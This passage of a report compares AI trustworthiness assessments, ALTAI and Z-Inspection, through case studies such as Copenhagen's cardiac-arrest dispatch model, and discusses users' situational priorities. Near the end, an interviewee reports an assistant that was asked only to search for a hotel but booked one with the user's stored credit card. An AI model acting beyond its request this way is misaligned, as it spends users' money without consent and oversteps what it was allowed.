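The second study was a randomised trial covering 5,242 calls. Dispatchers saw an alert on only some of the calls where the model suspected a cardiac arrest. Again the model recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did alone. But dispatchers who saw the alerts didn't recognise significantly more cases than those who didn't. The trial didn't measure survival, because that would have taken several cities or about eight years. Its results came out after the system was in use.

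The assessors confirmed the trial's findings from an anonymised dataset. They couldn't test the model because it belonged to the company and they hadn't signed a non-disclosure agreement.

#### The issues and tensions

Four working groups described what worried them and then merged their lists into ten issues.

| Requirement | Issues |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Nobody had defined whether the system should advise dispatchers or control them; it was unclear whether patients should have been part of the consent process for the trial |
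| Technical robustness and safety | More false alarms; possible cyberattacks; doubt about whether the system was a medical device and whether anyone had checked its safety sufficiently |
| Privacy and data governance | Protection of callers' identities |
| Transparency | Dispatchers couldn't find out why an alert appeared |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Training data with too few accents and languages; too little diversity among the patients and dispatchers in the trials |
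| Societal and environmental well-being | No clear benefit from the system |
| Accountability | None |

The last row is odd because the same article discusses at length who would be liable if a patient died after a dispatcher ignored a correct alert. The experts evidently considered liability, but it isn't on the final list.

The model missed more cardiac arrests when callers didn't speak Danish or had a heavy dialect. Some dispatchers, by contrast, speak several languages. A dispatcher who is reassured when the model gives no alert could therefore do the most harm to callers from ethnic minorities.

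Zicari and colleagues also recorded nine tensions, including one between the dispatchers' autonomy and accuracy. They reason that because the model catches more cases, forcing dispatchers to follow every alert might save more lives than letting them choose. But roughly four in five alerts were false, and sending ambulances to all of them could delay help for other patients. The trial protocol already contained a sensible compromise. A dispatcher who saw an alert was supposed to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing, which takes a few seconds and leaves the decision with the dispatcher.

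The team classified eight of the nine tensions as true dilemmas, which seems too many. One of the eight is the conflict between average accuracy and fairness to minority callers. But the team also recommends more representative training data, which it expects to make the system work better for people with dialects. If better data would help, this conflict is at least partly a dilemma in practice, and the service has less excuse for accepting it.

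#### The recommendations

The experts made five recommendations to the emergency services:

1. Help dispatchers to understand the alerts, for example by showing which words contributed most.
2. Retrain the model on data that represents the whole population, or tell dispatchers when not to rely on it.
3. Involve people who might be patients or callers in redesigning the system.
4. Study how the dispatchers' questions affect the model's accuracy, and adapt the questions and the system to each other.
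5. Ask the authorities whether the system needed certification as a medical device.

These were preliminary because the team had not yet verified the claims about the system. It planned to verify them with the claims and evidence method and the ALTAI web tool.

The evidence for the first recommendation is weaker than its wording suggests. In it, the experts write that the trial showed an important lack of trust among dispatchers, but earlier in the article they treat this as one of several hypotheses that still need testing. Dispatchers may instead have been tired of false alarms, or the alert may have been easy to overlook. If they were tired of false alarms, showing them the most important words might not help much.

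The dispatchers could have said which explanation was right. They had attended workshops on the alert's design, although the article elsewhere states that they weren't involved in designing the system. The article names patient representatives among the assessors but no dispatchers. Much of its account of the dispatchers' work comes from interviews and workshops with the system's owner.

None of the recommendations concerns whether Copenhagen should keep using the system in the meantime. The experts did ask, under well-being, how much improvement would justify using such a system at all. This was probably the most important question in the assessment for a service that had just learned that the alerts made no measurable difference.

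### How the two procedures compare

| | ALTAI | Z-Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Staff time; a free list and web tool | Months of work by a large team, so far unpaid |
| Independence | The organisation assesses itself | Outside experts work with the system's owners |
| Depth | Broad questions on all seven requirements | Detailed study of one system in its setting |
| Result | Seven scores and general recommendations | A report on issues, tensions and specific recommendations |

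#### Cost

The difference in cost is larger than it looks because the organisations pay nothing for the experts' time. The first Z-Inspection assessment, of a system that predicts heart disease, took from January 2019 to August 2020, and later ones took five to nine months. The experts volunteer or take part as researchers. This protects their independence, but Vetter and colleagues admit that contributions were uneven and that the teams lacked qualified people for desirable work such as reviewing code or trying to break into a system. A regulator with hundreds of systems to assess couldn't depend on volunteers. Interoperable Europe reports that the initiative plans a lighter process and guidance on when the full one is worthwhile.

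#### Independence

Z-Inspection is more independent than ALTAI, but less independent than a financial audit. Vetter and colleagues describe their assessments as both "self-assessments" and independent third-party assessments. In Copenhagen both descriptions were partly true. Most of the experts had no connection with the system, but Blomberg, who had led its development, took part and is one of the article's authors. The owners also decide whether to request an assessment and what information to provide, so they can withhold an embarrassing test result, as a company filling in ALTAI can.

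#### Depth

The Copenhagen team discovered problems that ALTAI's questions would probably not have revealed, such as doubt about whether dispatchers were supposed to obey the system. But an open process depends on its participants' expertise. Vetter and colleagues report that their teams had no specialists in human behaviour or in how people interact with computers. This gap is serious because the main puzzle in Copenhagen was why people didn't benefit from a model that outperformed them. A prepared list protects against such omissions, since a team that follows it will at least reach the question about over-reliance.

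#### When to assess

Owners can do more with the results of an assessment before launch, while they can still change the system. Copenhagen's dispatchers were already using theirs, but in 2022 a Z-Inspection team studied software that the Dutch province of Friesland was still developing to map grass on heathland from satellite images. According to Interoperable Europe, the maps were 80% accurate, compared with 65% for maps made by people. The team still concluded that the software wasn't ready. The training data was too limited, and the maps were checked on the ground only once every 12 years, so nobody could reliably say how robust the results were. The team also noted that farmers, who would never use the software, could lose some of their freedom if the maps led to stricter rules.

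For most organisations, it makes sense to begin with ALTAI and reserve Z-Inspection for systems where a mistake could make someone lose their life, health or livelihood. The Copenhagen team intended to use Z-Inspection first and then ALTAI.

### Generative AI

Neither procedure was written with generative AI in mind, and they have been adapted unevenly. The ALTAI website still presents the list from 2020. Some of its questions suit chatbots well, including those on emotional attachment, addictive use and whether people know they are dealing with a machine. The accuracy questions fit less well. A footnote to them suggests counting false positives and false negatives, which works for a system that sorts calls into two groups but not for one that writes an essay citing a source that doesn't exist.

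*TAI Scan Tool* (2025) presents a self-assessment tool that needs very little input from the user and relies on a language model that looks up relevant documents. The tool could save a small company a good deal of time, but if the model drafts the answers and nobody in the company thinks them through, the company loses the reflection that the expert group hoped to encourage. *Testing the applicability of a governance checklist* instead adapts ALTAI to higher education, combining it with theories of educational evaluation to assess AI that helps measure what students at Italian universities have learned.

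The Z-Inspection initiative turned to generative AI in August 2023 with a pilot on its use in universities. Ostfold University College's *New Pilot Project* describes a plan for an interdisciplinary team to examine specific uses, following UNESCO's guidance on AI in education. In December 2024, Zicari still presented the pilot as a new project and gave no results.

Z-Inspection should in principle be easier to adapt, because its experts start from a situation rather than a list. Deciding what the assessment should cover is harder. Copenhagen's system had one task and about 65 users, while students use the same chatbot to translate, revise and write whole essays. A team would have to choose a few of these uses, and a university would learn little about essays from its findings on translation.

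## How well do these assessments work in practice?

ALTAI helps teams notice and discuss problems, but its scores depend heavily on who answers the questions, and few published assessments report a change to the system. Most of the evidence comes from single projects, often publicly funded research, in which a team filled in the list once.

### Assessing a system without its documents

*Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, 2026) compares four assessments of an AI component that recommends products on a Norwegian website where people buy and sell used goods. The company that runs the website bought the component ready-made. The three researchers, whose expertise covered machine learning, data protection and how people use computers, each completed the ALTAI list alone. A senior manager and a senior technical employee of the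 company completed it together.

The researchers' scores differed widely, even though they had agreed in advance on what to assess, practised on the section about human agency and discussed the questions they found unclear. One researcher gave transparency zero, the other two gave it about 3, and the company gave it about 4. The four assessments were closest on technical robustness, where the scores were generally low.

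The researchers had no full description of the component's design or training data, and no results from tests for accuracy, bias or security. The company's own staff couldn't answer several questions about how the component worked. The technical lead explained that "we have bought standard off-the-shelf products". The researchers chose not to ask the supplier for its documents because they wanted to try ALTAI under the conditions deployers usually face. The study therefore can't show how much closer the scores would have been with full documentation.

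The tool has no "don't know" option, so the assessors had to guess. Suppose a company has to say whether anyone has tested the component for bias against older customers, but it has never seen the supplier's tests. Answering "no" may be unfair, and "yes" would be made up. A reader of the diagram therefore can't tell whether a low score means that the system is bad or that the assessor knows little about it.

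The resulting advice was too general to help much. One recommendation was to provide a "stop button", which makes sense for a robot but is hard to apply to a page of second-hand bicycles. The tool also didn't show which answers had led to which recommendations. The company said the exercise had been "very little useful" for evaluating the component, because the questions seemed aimed at firms that develop their own algorithms.

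The AI Act will help only some of the organisations in this position. Developers of high-risk systems will have to give deployers instructions for use, but a product recommender isn't high-risk, so its buyer can count only on the documents the contract requires the supplier to hand over. A deployer would therefore benefit from going through the list before signing, while it can still ask for those documents.

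### Developers who assess their own systems

AgeX is a Spanish research system that explains, in plain text, how software estimated a person's age from a dental X-ray. Such estimates can help establish whether someone is legally an adult, for example in criminal or migration cases. The developers completed ALTAI themselves and report an average score of 4.40 out of 5 in *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (Vivel-Couso, Vila-Blanco and colleagues, 2026). The lowest scores were 3.66 for human agency and 3.75 for societal and environmental well-being.

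In response to the score for human agency, the team added a disclaimer affirming its respect for human autonomy. It made no changes under the five requirements with higher scores, reasoning that AgeX was a prototype for research and dissemination. Yet the same article describes the assessment as "ensuring its trustworthiness for deployment in real-world applications". If changes were unnecessary only because AgeX was a prototype, the score is a poor guide to how the system would perform in an asylum case. In one test, the software estimated an age of 7 years and 9 months for a child of 7 years and 2 months. The same error would classify someone aged 17 and a half as an adult, and a disclaimer wouldn't stop a busy official from accepting the estimate.

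*Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be* (Saad, Dias and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of ALTAI in a European project that predicts people's risk of Parkinson's disease, its progression and their response to medication. Ten of the project's developers and data scientists rated how important 19 of ALTAI's topics were for their work, not how trustworthy the system was.

Accuracy and privacy were in the top group, with averages between 7.1 and 8.4 out of 10. Effects on work and skills got 4.8, and effects on society and democracy got 4.7. The lowest possible rating for a topic someone considered relevant was 3.3, so these two scores are lower than they look. The developers regarded environmental impact as unrelated to the project. Saad and colleagues warn that ten people from one project can't represent developers in general, and that the survey included no patients, carers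 or clinicians.

The voice assistant that helps workers check household appliances at a Whirlpool factory got no advice from ALTAI on its two lower-scoring requirements. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* suggests that questions that didn't apply, or had no suitable answer, affected the scores. It also criticises ALTAI for treating an AI system as software alone, without the people and procedures around it.

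Another possible explanation is the design of the web tool, which *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* (Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues, 2023) describes. The tool generates its recommendations from a team's answers to the blue questions, while the team rates its own compliance in the red questions. A team can therefore give itself a low rating and get no advice if its answers to the blue questions raised no concern.

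### Earlier studies

Rajamäki and colleagues saw the same mismatch in SHAPES, a European project on technology for people over 60. The leaders of three pilots filled in the list. One pilot monitored people with cognitive decline at home, another guided physical rehabilitation, and the third helped people with chronic diseases share health data across borders. Technical robustness had the worst result overall, yet two of the three pilots got no recommendations on it, while fairness received 43 recommendations.

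The SHAPES partners found the tool easy to use but its recommendations "extensive, repeated, and difficult to understand and use". They wrote a simpler list for other projects, but it still has 50 items.

Two years earlier, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, applied ALTAI to a prototype that brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian. Most of the questions were relevant, but those on emotional attachment weren't, because drivers don't converse with the braking system. The questions on society were too broad for one car-parts supplier to answer. The team asked for less repetition and for versions of the list for different industries and stages of development. The article on the voice assistant also criticizes ALTAI for suiting finished products better than systems in development.

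A group of lawyers, engineers and computer scientists used the list to plan a tool for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. In *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, Amram, Cignoni and colleagues (2022) found that yes-or-no answers weren't enough and that no single profession could answer all the questions. They suggest having an independent adviser interpret phrases such as "an adequate working definition of fairness".

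Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, review ALTAI without testing it on a system. They praise its breadth and the way it turns principles into practical steps. Their main criticism is that it applies the same standard to every organisation and system. The questions are the same for a start-up and a multinational, and for software that allocates aircraft seats and software that flies the aircraft. A bad result in the fundamental rights assessment doesn't lower the score.

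Radclyffe and colleagues want the score to reflect risk and the rights assessment, and organisations to be able to compare themselves with similar ones. They also call for independent auditors, and for public bodies to use the list in their own AI projects. Adjusting the score for risk is sensible, because some faults, such as those in a seating plan, do little harm. It is harder to justify adjusting it for a company's size, since a faulty tool is just as dangerous to a patient when a start-up made it.

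### Do different assessors reach the same answers?

Of these studies, only the Norwegian one had several people assess the same system separately. Tokas and colleagues describe the agreement between assessors as low, but they couldn't separate the effects of missing documents, vague questions and different values. Z-Inspection's experts had a similar problem when they mapped the issues in the COVID-19 case.

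Research on other kinds of assessment suggests that better documents would solve only part of the problem. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts rated the same AI responses about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. Much of the disagreement was systematic, because the experts had different views on how far AI should go in mental health. They agreed least on boundaries and ethical disclaimers, which matter directly for safety.

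*Deep learning in rib fracture imaging* reports a better result for a ten-item checklist used to judge published studies of medical AI. The raters' agreement averaged 0.771 across 25 studies, where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed completely on whether a study addressed a clinical need, but their agreement on explainability was only 0.190. The raters could look for most of the answers in the published text, whereas a team using ALTAI first has to find or create the evidence.

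More specific questions and a shared set of documents would therefore probably bring ALTAI scores closer together on topics like security testing. They would help less with fairness or effects on society, where two people can have the same facts and still disagree about what is acceptable. Tokas and colleagues sensibly recommend recording these disagreements and the reasons for them. Averaging the four transparency scores would hide that one assessor gave a zero.

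### Does self-assessment flatter the assessor?

None of these studies measured whether organisations rate themselves too generously. To test this, researchers would need developers and outsiders to score the same systems from the same documents.

The Norwegian study comes closest to answering this question, and its evidence is mixed. Of the four assessors, the company gave transparency the highest score, although its own staff couldn't answer several questions about the component. But it was harsher on itself elsewhere, giving most of the other requirements between 1 and 1.5, while one of the outside researchers gave most of them about 3.

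The melanoma assessment has a clearer example of a generous answer. Under human agency, the group wrote that there was no risk of relying too much on the tool, because it gave only pre-screening information. But under explainability, in the same table, the group noted that faulty AI can mislead both experienced and inexperienced clinicians. An independent reviewer would probably have asked how both statements could be true.

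Little has depended on an ALTAI score so far, so the assessors in these studies had few reasons to exaggerate. That would change if companies published their scores to attract customers. Radclyffe and colleagues would like AI systems to carry labels eventually, but they object to organisations grading themselves and argue that auditors should check the results.

### Can small firms afford it?

These studies don't report how much money or how many working hours an assessment took. Radclyffe and colleagues call self-assessment cheap, but it takes staff time. If a firm with ten employees assigns four of them to the assessment list for three days, it spends 12 working days before fixing anything, and it may still have nobody who can answer the legal or security questions.

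Three of the five organisations whose staff took part in the Parkinson's survey were small or medium-sized companies. But they belonged to a European consortium with university partners and an ethics board, which most small firms don't have.

Acting on the results can take more work than producing them. A small company that received a large share of the 43 recommendations on fairness would have to decide which ones mattered, because the tool doesn't rank them. An independent audit would help with this and would also guard against flattering answers. But Amram and colleagues warn that an audit may be time-consuming and expensive, so the firms with the least expertise are also the least able to pay for one.

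An assessment may also harm a firm's reputation. A start-up with few written procedures could get a low score that is reasonable for its stage of development, and Radclyffe and colleagues expect this to discourage start-ups from publishing their results.

Shorter checklists for low-risk systems would reduce the work. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, which presents a different AI checklist for healthcare providers in the UK's National Health Service, suggests them because staff may see a checklist as more bureaucracy. It also advises providers to reuse evidence from checks they already have to do. A small firm could do the same with ALTAI by copying from its data protection assessment.

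### Did any system change as a result?

A few did, but the reported changes were mostly small or still at the planning stage.

| Study | System | Reported effect of using ALTAI |
|---|---|---|
| Vivel-Couso and colleagues | Dental age estimation | A disclaimer about human autonomy |
| Saad and colleagues | Parkinson's prediction | Early discussion of fallback plans, accessibility and risk scores, which influenced the design |
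| Borg and colleagues | Pedestrian emergency braking | Design plans, such as telling drivers when the system is ready to intervene |
| Rajamäki and colleagues | Technology for older people | A simpler list of recommendations for other projects |
| Tokas and colleagues | Product recommender | No change reported |

The Parkinson's project reports the broadest effect, but it is unclear how much of it is due to ALTAI. Saad and colleagues write that several good practices, including regularly using stakeholders' feedback in design, arose from the project's practical demands and not because the list prescribed them. None of the five studies measured whether a system was more trustworthy after the assessment than before.

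Trying a system out with users sometimes had a more direct effect. In *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems for Health* (2025), a team judged that its software for reading X-rays met ALTAI's requirement on human agency because the interface made clear that AI was in use. Radiologists and other specialists then rated their trust in the results. They didn't fully trust the model, so the team worked to improve its reliability. Low trust doesn't prove that a system is unreliable, but here it gave the developers a reason to re-examine a system that had met the human agency requirement.

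The evidence on Z-Inspection has a similar gap. The published Copenhagen assessment ends with recommendations, so it can't show whether the emergency services followed them.

### The case for a fixed list

ALTAI raises the same known issues for every assessor, which is the strongest argument for it. The teams working on emergency braking and melanoma had little in common, but both had to consider whether people would rely on the system too much. Two of the SHAPES pilots also received advice on overreliance.

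The Parkinson's survey suggests that if the ten developers had chosen the topics themselves, they would probably have left out the environment and given little time to jobs or democracy. Because the project followed ALTAI, it had to address the requirement on societal and environmental well-being, and it plans to monitor how much computing power the models need. All three SHAPES pilots were also advised to reduce their environmental impact.

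This protection is incomplete because organisations may skip questions. The expert group could strengthen it by asking them to give a written reason for each question they skip, which a customer or auditor could then challenge.

A fixed question doesn't guarantee a good answer, as the melanoma group's answer on over-reliance shows. But because the group had to write its answer down, readers can find the contradiction. Even the Norwegian company, which got little from the exercise, called the list "very thorough". Two other groups that have used ALTAI want to keep it and add to it. Stahl and Leach (2023), in *Assessing the ethical and social concerns of artificial intelligence in neuroinformatics research*, conclude that it works best alongside other tools and rules. Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues, in *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, consider it suitable as the core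 of an ethics assessment.

The scores are a weak basis for comparing systems, though defenders also argue that a shared list makes comparison possible. The tool's makers haven't published how each answer affects the scores, and users disagree on how to read them. Vivel-Couso and colleagues treat a high score as a good result, while Rajamäki and colleagues write that it corresponds to a high number of recommendations. Better measures aren't yet available for most requirements. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, drew on 63 publications and found well-developed measures only for fairness.

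Comparing the answers themselves is more useful than comparing scores. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two tools that check prescriptions, and asks both suppliers what they have done to prevent over-reliance. One sends the results of a trial with 30 pharmacists, and the other says that it offers training. The hospital has learned something important without a score. But it can compare the suppliers only on the questions it thought to ask, and ALTAI's questions were written in 2020 without knowledge of this hospital's pharmacists.

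## What do predefined frameworks leave out about a user's situation?

Two nurses in a hypothetical hospital get the same alert from an AI system that checks patients' pulse, temperature and blood tests for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alert reads "High risk. Call a doctor." Both nurses know that about one in five of these alerts is correct.

A night nurse on a surgical ward has a patient who came back from an operation two hours ago. A fast pulse is common at that point, and the nurse can see that it has been slowing since the last dose of painkiller. The one doctor covering four wards is busy with someone who is bleeding. The nurse decides to check the patient again in 15 minutes before calling the doctor.

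The day nurse comes from an agency and is working a first shift on a medical ward. The patient has dementia and can't describe symptoms, and the nurse doesn't know what is normal for this patient. A doctor is sitting at the next desk, so the nurse calls the doctor at once.

Both nurses have good reasons. The system is equally accurate on both wards and leaves both nurses free to decide, so an assessor who looked only at the system would find no difference. But the nurses know different things about the patient, and a needless call would have different consequences in each case. These are situational considerations, which a user weighs when deciding whether to rely on a system in a particular situation. They include the task, the stakes, the workplace, and the user's own aims and values.

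No expert group could have put the bleeding patient on a list, and it would be unfair to expect that. But an assessment should reveal what the nurses need in order to decide well. Suppose the screen has only two buttons, "accept" and "dismiss". The night nurse has to press "dismiss" in order to wait, and the hospital's monthly report then counts the alert as ignored. A third button, "remind me in 15 minutes", would solve the problem. An assessment based on a predefined list could fail to suggest it for any of these reasons:

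- The list has no question about the problem.
- The list has a question, but developers or managers answer it on the nurses' behalf.
- Nurses rank the issues differently from one situation to the next, so no single answer suits them all.

The remedies differ too. Experts can add a missing question, and an organisation that has been answering for its users can ask them instead. If priorities change with the situation, the system has to leave room for users to decide, because neither a longer list of questions nor a survey before launch will be enough.

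### Is the question missing?

ALTAI, the European self-assessment list, leaves out few issues altogether because many of its questions are very broad. The High-Level Expert Group on AI included one on whether a system could interfere with users' decisions in some other "unintended and undesirable way", and one on whether it affects "human work and work arrangements". The problem with the buttons would fit under either. But questions this broad mainly help a team that has already noticed the problem, since a manager who has never watched a nurse deal with an alert could read both without thinking of it.

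ALTAI has a question about end-users relying on a system too much, but none about them relying on it too little. Too little reliance may be why the alerts in Copenhagen didn't help dispatchers recognise more cardiac arrests. ALTAI also has no question about whether users have time to act on an output, or whether their employer will blame them for overriding one that turns out to be right.

The experts came close to addressing the night nurse's situation when they wrote that human oversight can include "the decision not to use an AI system in a particular situation". But in the matching question, the team only ticks which forms of oversight apply and doesn't have to say who can make that decision. That person could be a senior manager who is asleep during the nurse's shift.

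Users' own aims are also missing. One question is whether the organisation monitors if the system is "meeting the intended goals", which a team would normally take to mean the developer's or the hospital's goals. The hospital and the night nurse both want to treat sepsis early, but the nurse also wants patients to sleep, and no question prompts the team to find this out.

Missing questions are the least serious of the three problems, because a few extra lines would cover most of them and organisations may already add their own.

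### Who answers for the users?

ALTAI addresses its questions to the organisation that develops or deploys the system, but several of them concern contact with users and affected people.

| Subject of the question | Whom the organisation would hear from | About what |
|---|---|---|
| User surveys | Users, continuously | Whether they understand the system's decisions |
| Definition of fairness | Affected communities, such as older or disabled people | Which definition is correct |
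| Assistive technology | People who need it | Planning and development |
| Contact with the development team | Possible end-users and affected people | Not specified |
| Introduction at work | Affected workers and their representatives | The system's introduction, in advance |
| Reporting process | End-users, workers, suppliers and others | Vulnerabilities, risks and bias |
| Stakeholder participation | "The widest range of possible stakeholders" | Design and development |

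Only the question on surveys involves going back to users repeatedly, and it concerns only their understanding. Both nurses understand the alert and would say so in a survey, but the hospital would learn nothing about the buttons or the doctor who covers four wards. In a footnote, the High-Level Expert Group on AI advises organisations whose developers have no direct contact with users to "highlight any misunderstandings to the developing team". That feedback would not necessarily cover users who understand the system and have good reason to ignore it.

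The subsection on stakeholder participation contains only one question, whether the team considered a mechanism for including stakeholders in design and development. A company that considered a panel of nurses and rejected it as too expensive could truthfully answer yes. The experts introduce the subsection by recommending regular feedback after deployment, but the question covers only the period before it.

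ALTAI suggests including front-line staff in the assessment team, but organisations don't have to do so. A nurse on the team might quickly mention the buttons, but can speak only for the wards they know. If that nurse works days, the hospital might never hear about the night shift.

### Do users mean the same things as experts?

Speaking for users would do little harm if developers could guess what users want. *Bridging the Knowledge Gap* (Benk, Wettstein and colleagues, 2025) studied how ordinary users understand the standards experts apply to large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

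The researchers took the 13 standards they found most often in the literature, such as privacy, fairness and robustness. They interviewed 12 people, including a teacher, a musician and a private banker, for 45 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees first defined standards in their own words, then read formal definitions and named the criteria they would use to judge whether a chatbot met four to six of the standards. The researchers sorted the answers into 68 criteria. In an online survey, 379 other people rated the importance of each standard from 1 to 100 and chose between pairs of criteria.

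| Standard | Average importance |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 87.3 |
| Safety | 86.6 |
| Security | 86.0 |
| Accountability | 77.4 |
| Fairness | 77.0 |
| Performance | 75.8 |
| Sustainability (lowest) | 61.4 |

These priorities resemble those of the ten developers and data scientists in the Parkinson's project, who also put privacy near the top and saw no connection between their project and the environment. The comparison is rough, because the developers rated topics for a single medical project and the users rated standards for chatbots in general. But it suggests that developers can sometimes guess which headings users care about. Benk and colleagues, however, cite *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, a 2022 study by Jakesch and colleagues, as evidence that users may understand and rank standards differently than developers expect.

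The clearer differences are in what people mean by each heading. The interviewees thought of safety mainly as protection of their data, whereas ALTAI's questions on general safety deal with faults, threats and misuse. On transparency, about four in five survey participants considered information about how a company handles their data more important than information about the model's output. ALTAI's transparency questions are mostly about tracing and explaining outputs. Its privacy questions cover personal data, but they concern the organisation's safeguards more than what it tells users. A developer could therefore do well on ALTAI's transparency questions without telling users how it handles their data.

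Developers may guess wrongly what people mean by fairness, even though the word is familiar. Benk and colleagues mention a study of loan decisions by Saxena and colleagues (2018), in which the public preferred to define fairness as treating people in proportion to their merit. A bank's developers might instead have chosen equal approval rates for different groups. ALTAI's question about consulting affected communities on the definition helps because the team can't answer it honestly without talking to someone outside the organisation.

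The interviews can't show whether expert frameworks lack a whole heading, because the researchers supplied the 13 standards. Participants came closest to naming a missing heading when they discussed their wider concerns, and several felt they had no real choice about AI. The private banker said, "I have no control anyway," and wanted a certification label from someone trustworthy. ALTAI covers the right to withdraw consent to the use of personal data, but not whether a person can decline to use the system.

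The interviewees were also largely unsure what accountability and auditability involved, and the banker couldn't imagine what an audit would examine. Benk and colleagues distinguish criteria that users can check in a company's documents, criteria they can check while using a chatbot, and criteria they can hardly check at all, such as whether its answers present balanced viewpoints. Users can therefore say what they want from a system, but they often can't tell whether they are getting it.

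Researchers have also concentrated on the system. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 43 conference papers and found that work on trustworthiness often favoured technical precision at the expense of social and ethical considerations. They describe trustworthiness as a contested concept, shaped by those who have the power to define it. A hospital that assesses its own system has the power to define trustworthiness for its nurses, even if it does not wish to misuse that power.

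### Do priorities change with the situation?

ALTAI includes a question on whether the organisation documents conflicts between requirements and explains its trade-offs. A hospital might decide that missing a case of sepsis is much worse than a false alarm, and set its alert system to give more alerts. That suits a day nurse with a doctor at the next desk, but a night nurse would prefer fewer alerts while one doctor is covering four wards. Even if the hospital documented its reasons perfectly, the setting would still be wrong for one of them.

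There is good evidence that trust varies between users. In *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems*, Bach, Khan and colleagues (2022) examined 23 studies published between 2011 and 2021. They identified users' characteristics as an influence on trust in 22 of the studies, technical and design features in 12, and socio-ethical considerations, such as data protection and clear accountability, in eight. They also found that context affects trust, and they recommend adapting a system's features to its users.

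These counts show how many studies identified an influence, not how strong it was, and they partly depend on what researchers chose to look for. The studies also predate the spread of today's chatbots. Trust can also vary for bad reasons. Bach and colleagues list smiling and a lower-pitched voice among the features that raised trust in virtual agents, but neither would help a nurse judge an alert about sepsis.

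Benk and colleagues studied priorities more directly, in a survey whose participants differed considerably. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average, was between 17 and 24 points for the standards in the table. For comparison, the averages for privacy and sustainability are 26 points apart. Some of this spread may come from people who gave high or low numbers to everything, so it doesn't prove that participants ranked the standards differently. But a developer who relied on the averages would still misjudge many users.

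The survey participants rated each standard once, for language models in general, so their ratings can show differences between people but not changes in one person's priorities. One interviewee, the teacher, would have named explainability and privacy as most relevant before the interview, but named accountability afterwards. The conversation changed the teacher's priorities, not a new situation. An organisation could therefore get different answers from the same user depending on how much that user had discussed the subject first.

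Researchers could test whether priorities change with the situation by asking the same nurses to rank the same issues on a quiet afternoon and on a night with one doctor for four wards. Neither Bach and colleagues nor Benk and colleagues report such a test, so the claim rests more on examples than on measurement. The examples are still persuasive, because it would be hard to argue that either nurse should have done what the other did.

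### Have the guidelines already answered the objection?

The experts foresaw much of this criticism. In the European Commission's draft of December 2018, they called the assessment list "non-exhaustive" and expected assessors to adapt it to specific use cases. In the final guidelines, they wrote that such a list will never be exhaustive or capture every contextual detail, and that organisations must tailor it to the use case.

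These remarks are a fair answer to the complaint about missing questions. The hospital can add a question about whether nurses can postpone an alert, and the experts would approve. But this answer also means that critics can no longer use any omission, however serious, to show that the list has failed.

The remarks don't address organisations that answer on their users' behalf. Tailoring a list requires knowing what is special about the use case, and a hospital is likely to add the questions it already knows are important. The experts concede the objection here, because the knowledge needed to complete the list has to come from outside it. They don't explain how to find out, for example, what a nurse considers during a night shift.

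Tailoring a list to the use case can't account for changing priorities either. Both nurses belong to the same use case, sepsis detection by nursing staff in one hospital. However carefully the hospital tailored its list, both nurses would get the same one.

The requirement for human oversight is a better defence of the guidelines. A fire code requires several exits and lets the people in the building choose between them, because they can see where the smoke is. Similarly, a nurse who may override an alert can act on reasons that no expert foresaw, so the framework doesn't need to list those reasons.

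This defence is largely right, and explains why a rule written in Brussels can be useful on a ward its writers never visited. But the freedom to override an alert does little for a nurse who has no time to think, lacks the necessary information or expects a reprimand. The night nurse has that freedom, but has to record a sensible decision to wait as a dismissal. The people who work on a ward are most likely to know which of these obstacles exist there, which is why some assessments start with interviews.

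### When users choose the purpose

Tailoring a list to the use case requires knowing the use case in advance, as with the sepsis system. General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, can translate, explain, advise or chat, and each user decides what to use them for. One of ALTAI's questions is about defining the risks "in each specific use case", and another is about whether the data represent the environment in which people will use the system. The developer of a general-purpose assistant can answer these questions only for the uses it has thought of.

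A person's priorities for an AI system can change from one request to the next. In a single evening, someone might ask an assistant to translate a recipe, then ask whether two medicines are safe together, then talk about a quarrel with their sister. A rough translation is good enough for the recipe. For the medicines, accuracy matters most, along with a source the person can check. For the quarrel, the person may care more about privacy and whether the assistant just agrees with everything they say.

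The study by Benk and colleagues illustrates how hard it is to capture a user's situation in a survey. 48% of participants said they mainly used language models for questions and answers, 24% for creating content, 10% for proofreading, 9% for summarising and 4% for translation. Eight participants were still experimenting and didn't trust the models enough for real tasks. But everyone rated the standards for language models as a whole, so the results can't show whether people who proofread want something different from people who ask questions.

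The user's purpose matters even more when an assistant acts on their behalf. One interviewee, a social worker, described asking a system to search for a hotel and having it book one immediately because it had access to their credit card. A developer can add a confirmation step, which would protect this user, but someone who had asked the assistant to arrange a whole trip might find it tiresome to confirm every booking. The appropriate amount of oversight depends on what the user meant by the request.

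#### AI as a companion

A November 2026 Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries indicates that young people use AI for several purposes. Of the respondents, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice, and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Since the first two figures add up to 150%, at least half of the respondents must have used AI for both information and advice.

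The Gallup figures don't separate companion apps from general-purpose assistants, but assistants built for other work can also become companions. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports on a May 2026 survey in which 27% of US adults used AI for social, emotional and personal purposes, and about a third of those users considered it a friend. In Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, the center's director, Lee Rainie, connects these relationships with the adoption of models like ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot.

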